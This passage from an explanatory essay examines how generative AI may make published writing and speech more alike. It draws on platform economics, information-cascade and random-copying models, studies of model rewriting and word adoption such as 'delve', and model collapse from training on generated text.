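At the lower cost, the neglected third topic gets covered, which gives readers slightly more variety. But repetition increases far more, with the number of pairs of articles on the same topic rising from 13 to 27,230.

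How a platform pays its writers can remove the reward for difference altogether. If it pays a fixed $1.50 for every article on the first topic and $1 for every article on the second, all eight sellers will choose the first, however crowded it gets. Payment per view is less extreme, because articles on the same topic compete for the same readers. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, describes this competition with a formula:

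*revenue per text = creator's share × (audience / number of texts)^α*

The audience and the number of texts are both counted within one type of content, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much crowding reduces the revenue per text. If α is 0.5 and the number of texts quadruples while the audience stays the same, the revenue per text halves. A writer with substantial costs may then stop, but a creator whose AI text costs nothing still makes a profit.

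In this model, AI creators also post whatever the system produces instead of what they would have chosen to write. Texts of the types it overproduces flood the platform, while some niches have too few. Chaimanowong shows that a platform could earn more by using part of its revenue to reward valuable contributions, even if it can't tell which texts are AI-written. The result depends on the assumption that AI creators make no real effort to customise what they post.

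Original writers may do badly in another market, the sale of text for training AI. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant AI company that buys work from human creators. The company prefers representative data, so its prices fall furthest below the socially best level for the most original creators. The researchers call this an originality penalty. Stronger copyright doesn't remove it in the model, because creators who own their work still have to sell it to a powerful buyer. The researchers propose an intermediary that would bargain for creators as a group and pay each according to what their work adds.

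### Templates and small audiences

Commercial writing was formulaic long before AI. A plumbing company that served 500 towns could write one web page and change only the town's name. Such pages are easy to recognise because nearly every word is the same. At 5 cents a page, a model could write 500 differently worded versions for $25, all giving the same advice in the same order. A study by He and Govindan left out pages that shared more than half their text with others on the same site, so the machine-written sites it found weren't just filling in a template like this.

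Some readers like formulaic books. An earlier version of Reimers and Waldfogel's study quotes advice to use AI for romances and thrillers, because these genres have loyal readers and "predictable structures". A romance reader who finishes several books a month may want each one to be much like the last.

Cheap text can also reach people whom expensive text doesn't. Scientific American gives the example of chapbooks, small booklets that sold for pennies in Britain and carried news and stories to places where books were rare. Kommers et al. make the same argument for slop. Many things that people would read are never produced, because the audience for each is too small to cover the cost. The third topic in the table is one example, and a walking guide to a town with only a few hundred visitors a year might be another.

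The book market offers some support. Up to nine times as many new travel titles appeared in 2025 as in 2022, the fastest growth of any category. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by less than 1 per cent in 2023 and about 7 per cent in 2025. The latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), reports that established authors kept publishing as many books without AI as before. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI crowded out other work in a large stock-image marketplace but increased the quality and variety of the images on sale.

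However, a gain of 7 per cent is small when the number of new books has tripled. Most AI books have hardly any readers. Those in the sample had 6 ratings on average, compared with 82 for books without detected AI, partly because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. The 7 per cent may also be too high, because it comes from a kind of model in which another book can never make readers worse off. The estimate therefore leaves out the time readers spend searching through unwanted books.

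The sales figures can't show how many of the new books serve a neglected audience, because a first guide to a small town and a fortieth guide to Paris each count as one new travel book. Researchers could sort each month's releases by subject and calculate the effective number of subjects. If releases tripled and that number barely changed, most of the new books would be on subjects that already had many, such as Paris. Even a large increase wouldn't show whether the books differed in style, since the only guide to a small town can still begin with the same sentence as the guides to Paris.

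## How people and models copy one another

Texts can become more alike because writers copy one another, with or without AI. Someone writing the first guide to a small town will probably read guides to other places beforehand, and most people who announce a new job have seen others do it. Copying can also spread a model's habits to people who never use it, and back into models trained on their writing.

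### When copying is the sensible choice

Two papers from 1992 explain how sensible people can all make the same choice for very little reason. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose one after another between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 per cent chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person whose tip favours A goes first and picks A.

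The second person can work out what the first tip was. It cancels out their own, so they rely on the 51 per cent and choose A as well. They would have chosen A whatever their tip, so the third person learns nothing new from their choice. The third person is in the same position and also picks A, as does everyone after them, although the 100 tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

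In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch say that an information cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on what they privately know. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. They see what earlier people did but not why, and they toss a coin if the evidence is balanced.

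Suppose people are deciding in turn whether to open a job announcement with a confession of failure, and each person's hunch about whether this works is right 70 per cent of the time. The first person follows their hunch. The second does the same if their hunch agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. Suppose both use the confession, but the third person's hunch is against it.

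| Event | Probability if the opening is good | Probability if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| First person uses it | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second person then uses it | 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 | 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 |
| Third person's hunch is against it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.1785 | 0.1365 |

The chance that the opening is good is 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or 57 per cent, so the third person should use it despite their unfavourable hunch. They would also use it if their hunch were favourable, so the fourth person learns nothing from their choice and should copy the opening too.

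With these numbers, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 0.04 per cent. Cascades settle on the right choice about 75 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than one person alone. A majority vote among eleven people, each following an independent hunch, would be right 92 per cent of the time.

Even a cascade that settles on the more effective opening reduces variety. If everyone followed their own hunch, 30 per cent of people would use the less effective one, whereas in such a cascade almost nobody does.

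The calculation also assumes that the hunches are independent. If the first two people asked the same assistant how to begin, their agreement counts as only one hunch, and the third person's contrary hunch would exactly balance it. A third person who doesn't know about the assistant will copy them too readily.

Direct evidence of cascades in shared prompts or post formats is lacking, and the theory fits them imperfectly. It assumes that an opening works equally well for everyone and doesn't become less effective with use. People on social media can also see how many likes a post received, so they know more than just that someone wrote it.

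### Popularity and chance

To show that copying changed people's choices, researchers need to know what similar people choose when they can't see others' choices. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) made this comparison with 14,341 people and 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this second group to one of eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

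In every world, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. The worlds also favoured different songs. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which ranked the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, reversed the songs' true popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

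A library of prompts sorted by number of uses is much like the ranked list of songs. The most popular prompt may be better than the worst one, but its lead over the others could be largely luck. The comparison is limited because participants chose among finished songs, while writers can alter the prompts they copy.

The eight worlds also suggest how to tell imitation among people from the influence of a shared model. Groups that copy only their own members should settle on different favourites, so texts become more alike within each group but not between groups. A model that offers every group the same draft would push them all in the same direction. Trott's *Language models and language change* draws a similar contrast between the "homogenization hypothesis", in which widespread use of language models fixes existing habits in place, and the "nova hypothesis", in which it produces many micro-languages,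 each tuned to a particular user or model.

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, show that a few choices can become very popular even if nobody has any preferences. In their model, each of N people copies someone at random from the previous round, except for a small share, μ, who invent something new. Once the mix has settled down,

*chance that two people make the same choice = 1 / (1 + 2Nμ)*

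Suppose 1,000 people write posts, and each round most of them copy an opening line from someone chosen at random. If 1 per cent invent their own line each round, the chance that two randomly chosen people use the same one eventually settles at about 5 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent do, it settles at about 33 per cent. If AI drafts led fewer people to think of their own openings, posts could therefore become much more alike even if nobody preferred the openings that survived.

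The random-copying model reproduces the pattern of popularity found in American first names, patents and the decorations on 7,000-year-old German pottery, where a few variants are very common and most are rare. That doesn't prove that people copied at random, since other processes can produce similar patterns. But a stock phrase can become common even if it is no better than its rivals and no language model helped spread it.

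Random copying is also a useful baseline, because it should make words that AI favours fall in frequency as often as they rise. In large groups, it changes word frequencies slowly. Among a million writers who copied one another once a month, a word that 1 per cent of them used would typically drift by only about 5 per cent of its frequency in two years.

### When a model rewrites people's texts

The clearest evidence that models reduce differences between writers comes from having models rewrite finished texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, used more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. In its rewriting experiment, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release.

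The researchers gave each text a score for the complexity of its writing and compared the variance of the scores before and after. They report significant falls of 21 to 50 per cent across datasets and models. In the detailed results for two of the prompts, one to rephrase the text and one to correct its syntax and grammar, variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text, but rose by about 23 per cent when Llama corrected the arXiv abstracts.

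The content seems to have changed much less. In 87 per cent of cases, a text and its rewritten version had an embedding similarity above 0.95, although such scores can miss small changes in meaning. A person who asks an assistant to polish a job announcement may keep the facts but lose much of their distinctive style.

When models rewrite texts, they remove some information about the writer. The researchers trained programs to guess authors' traits, such as age, personality and political affiliation, from their original texts. On the rewritten versions, the programs' accuracy score fell by about 6 points out of 100 on average, though they still did better than chance. The programs also more often mistook authors for Democrats, men or older people, so the models were moving texts towards a certain kind of writer as well as making them less varied.

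These experiments show how the models changed the texts but not how much of that change people would have accepted. The models were also several generations old by the time the journal published the results.

### Changes in published writing

Sourati and colleagues also tracked Reddit stories, arXiv abstracts and local news on the website Patch from 2018 onwards. In all three, the variance in writing complexity fell after ChatGPT's release. In the arXiv abstracts, it was already falling and then fell faster.

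The share of texts that a detector identified as AI-written helped to predict later changes in variance for Reddit and arXiv, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is weaker than it sounds, because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data.

These trends could have either of two explanations: people may have published more text that a model wrote or polished, or they may have started to write like a model themselves. The researchers suggest that exposure and imitation could have changed news writing even without direct use of AI, but their data don't test this. A more direct test would measure variance only among texts that people are known to have written without AI.

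Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for words that AI overuses in news writing. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini completed up to 100,000 half-sentences from articles published in 2020 and 2021, and Juzek compared its continuations with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

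Juzek then measured how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their combined frequency rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. The mean change was a rise of 15.1 per cent, while a comparison set of words that the model used about as often as people did fell by 4.5 per cent. The overused words became 25.5 per cent more frequent in English and 88.9 per cent more frequent in Romanian, but 33.2 per cent less frequent in Persian.

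Juzek presents this as a correlation. The mix of news sites in the collection changed over the years, and nobody recorded which articles journalists had written with AI. Some of the words were also becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, so AI may have sped up an existing trend.

AI's favourite words can become more common without making texts more alike. If 99 per cent of writers say "explore" and 1 per cent say "delve", a rise in "delve" to 10 per cent increases the variety of verbs. Variety would fall only if "delve" went on to replace "explore".

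This may help to explain the results of *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), which examined the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. AI's marker words spiked around 2024 and then faded, but the papers' vocabulary became more varied and their sentence rhythm didn't become more uniform. Phrases shared between papers, the most direct sign of convergence, began to increase in 2021, before ChatGPT, and were back at their historical level in 2026.

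The researchers conclude that AI sped up a long drift towards denser prose but did not start it. Their evidence comes from one academic field, where reviewers and editors had shaped the writing long before AI. Still, it shows that AI's marker words can spread through a body of writing without making the texts permanently more alike.

### Words people say without a model

Unscripted speech is a better test of imitation, because a speaker can't paste in a model's sentence. The latest version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) covers 824,634 podcast episodes. The researchers used software to filter out monologues and scripted shows. They identified the words ChatGPT favoured by having it edit human texts, then compared each word's use in podcasts with that of a combination of other words that had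 followed a similar pattern of use in the past.

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above the expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Use of the word also rose in education and business podcasts, but fell slightly in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common and eight less common. If people had been copying words at random, roughly as many should have fallen as risen. The researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no comparable change.

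The podcasts can't show whether speakers picked up the words from a chatbot, from articles written with one or from other speakers. The researchers therefore ran a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose which one the partner would consistently use. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present.

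Participants used the AI's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. When they had to choose between the two, they picked the AI's word 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about the partner's vocabulary.

This experiment is good evidence that people can pick up a chatbot's words without meaning to, but it took place in one session, so it can't show how long the habit lasts. The effect on variety may be modest. If people would otherwise split evenly between "mug" and "cup", and an assistant said "mug" to all of them, a 63 per cent preference would raise the chance that two people choose the same word from 50 to only 53 per cent. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect. A popular assistant also talks to millions of people at once, while most human speakers influence only those around them.

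### Training on generated text

Models can also learn one another's habits. Developers take much of their training text from the web, where AI now helps write a substantial share of pages. They also deliberately train models on other models' answers, as in the fine-tuning of OLMo 3.

The best-known warning about this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. If each model learns only from the output of the one before, the process resembles random copying without any invention. A form that makes up a share p of the old model's output will be missing from all N of the new model's training texts with probability

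*(1 − p)^N*

A metaphor that appears in 1 per cent of texts has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 training texts, but only a 0.004 per cent chance with 1,000. Once the metaphor is gone, a model that only reproduces its training text can't bring it back. Commercial training sets are so large that chance alone should eliminate only extremely rare forms.

A slight preference for common forms does more damage, because it compounds. In the earlier example of the hundred writers and their metaphors for time, suppose that every new model raises each metaphor's share of its training text to the power of 1.1, a mild form of the sharpening that low temperatures and preference training cause. This invented example shows the mix after ten rounds.

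| Text | River | Thief | Weaver | The 20 rare images together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original writers | 40% | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Ten rounds, half of the text from the original writers each time | 44% | 26% | 15% | 16% |
| Ten rounds, only model output | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0.1% |

The rare images nearly vanish when all the text in each round comes from the model, but most survive when the original writers supply half of it, because a form then can't fall below half of its original share. Rare forms are therefore most at risk when models favour common ones, developers replace older text, and little varied human writing is added.

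Sourati and colleagues predict that homogenisation "will only intensify" as more AI-influenced text enters the training data. The example suggests that this depends on developers, who could keep archives from before 2022 or give more weight to human writing. But Fortier and colleagues found with their sandwich metaphor that a single example of a rare form may not be enough to make a model use it.

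Later research has questioned how much protection new human writing offers. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language no longer provides independent protection if people adopt the models' words. Their podcast results suggest that this protection is weaker but not gone, since the use of many words changed little and some of the increases reversed. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites the 2024 result alongside later studies of "knowledge collapse", which extend the concern from how people write to what they know.

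### Avoiding words that sound like AI

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked in mid-2024 and then fell below the level the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT. In the most recent six months of data, it was 15 per cent below that level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in a sample covering all kinds of podcasts. By then the press and social media had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common. Geng and Trotta, whom Kosch and colleagues cite, found a similar split in academic writing, where several notorious words declined sharply in early 2024 while "significant" kept rising.

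Bikhchandani and colleagues predicted that cascades would be fragile in this way. A cascade is based on very little information, so a small piece of public news can reverse it. People who learn that a word makes them sound like a chatbot have a good reason to stop using it.

Avoidance may not fully explain the decline, because OpenAI's newer models also use "delve" much less. That alone could return the word to its old level, but it doesn't easily explain a fall below that level. Speakers could conceivably be imitating the newer models, which tend to remove the word when they edit a text.

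Avoiding the same well-known AI words won't necessarily make people's writing less alike. If a thousand people announcing new jobs all delete "thrilled" and the dashes from the same draft, their posts will still be nearly identical. People can also copy one another's ways of avoiding these words, just as they copied the original phrases.

In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva (2026) tested what happens when people keep trying to sound human. Each participant edited a news article to make it read less like AI writing, then passed it to the next. Mezeklieva told them to imagine an AI that had already learned the previous editors' tricks. No chain of editors ran out of ideas, but the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied. Sentence complexity did not change systematically.

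The experiment measured variety within each article, not between articles, so it can't show whether people who avoid AI's style become more like one another. It does suggest that they may sound human by writing more simply instead of more inventively. Mezeklieva also points out that whatever people do to sound human can end up in later models' training data.
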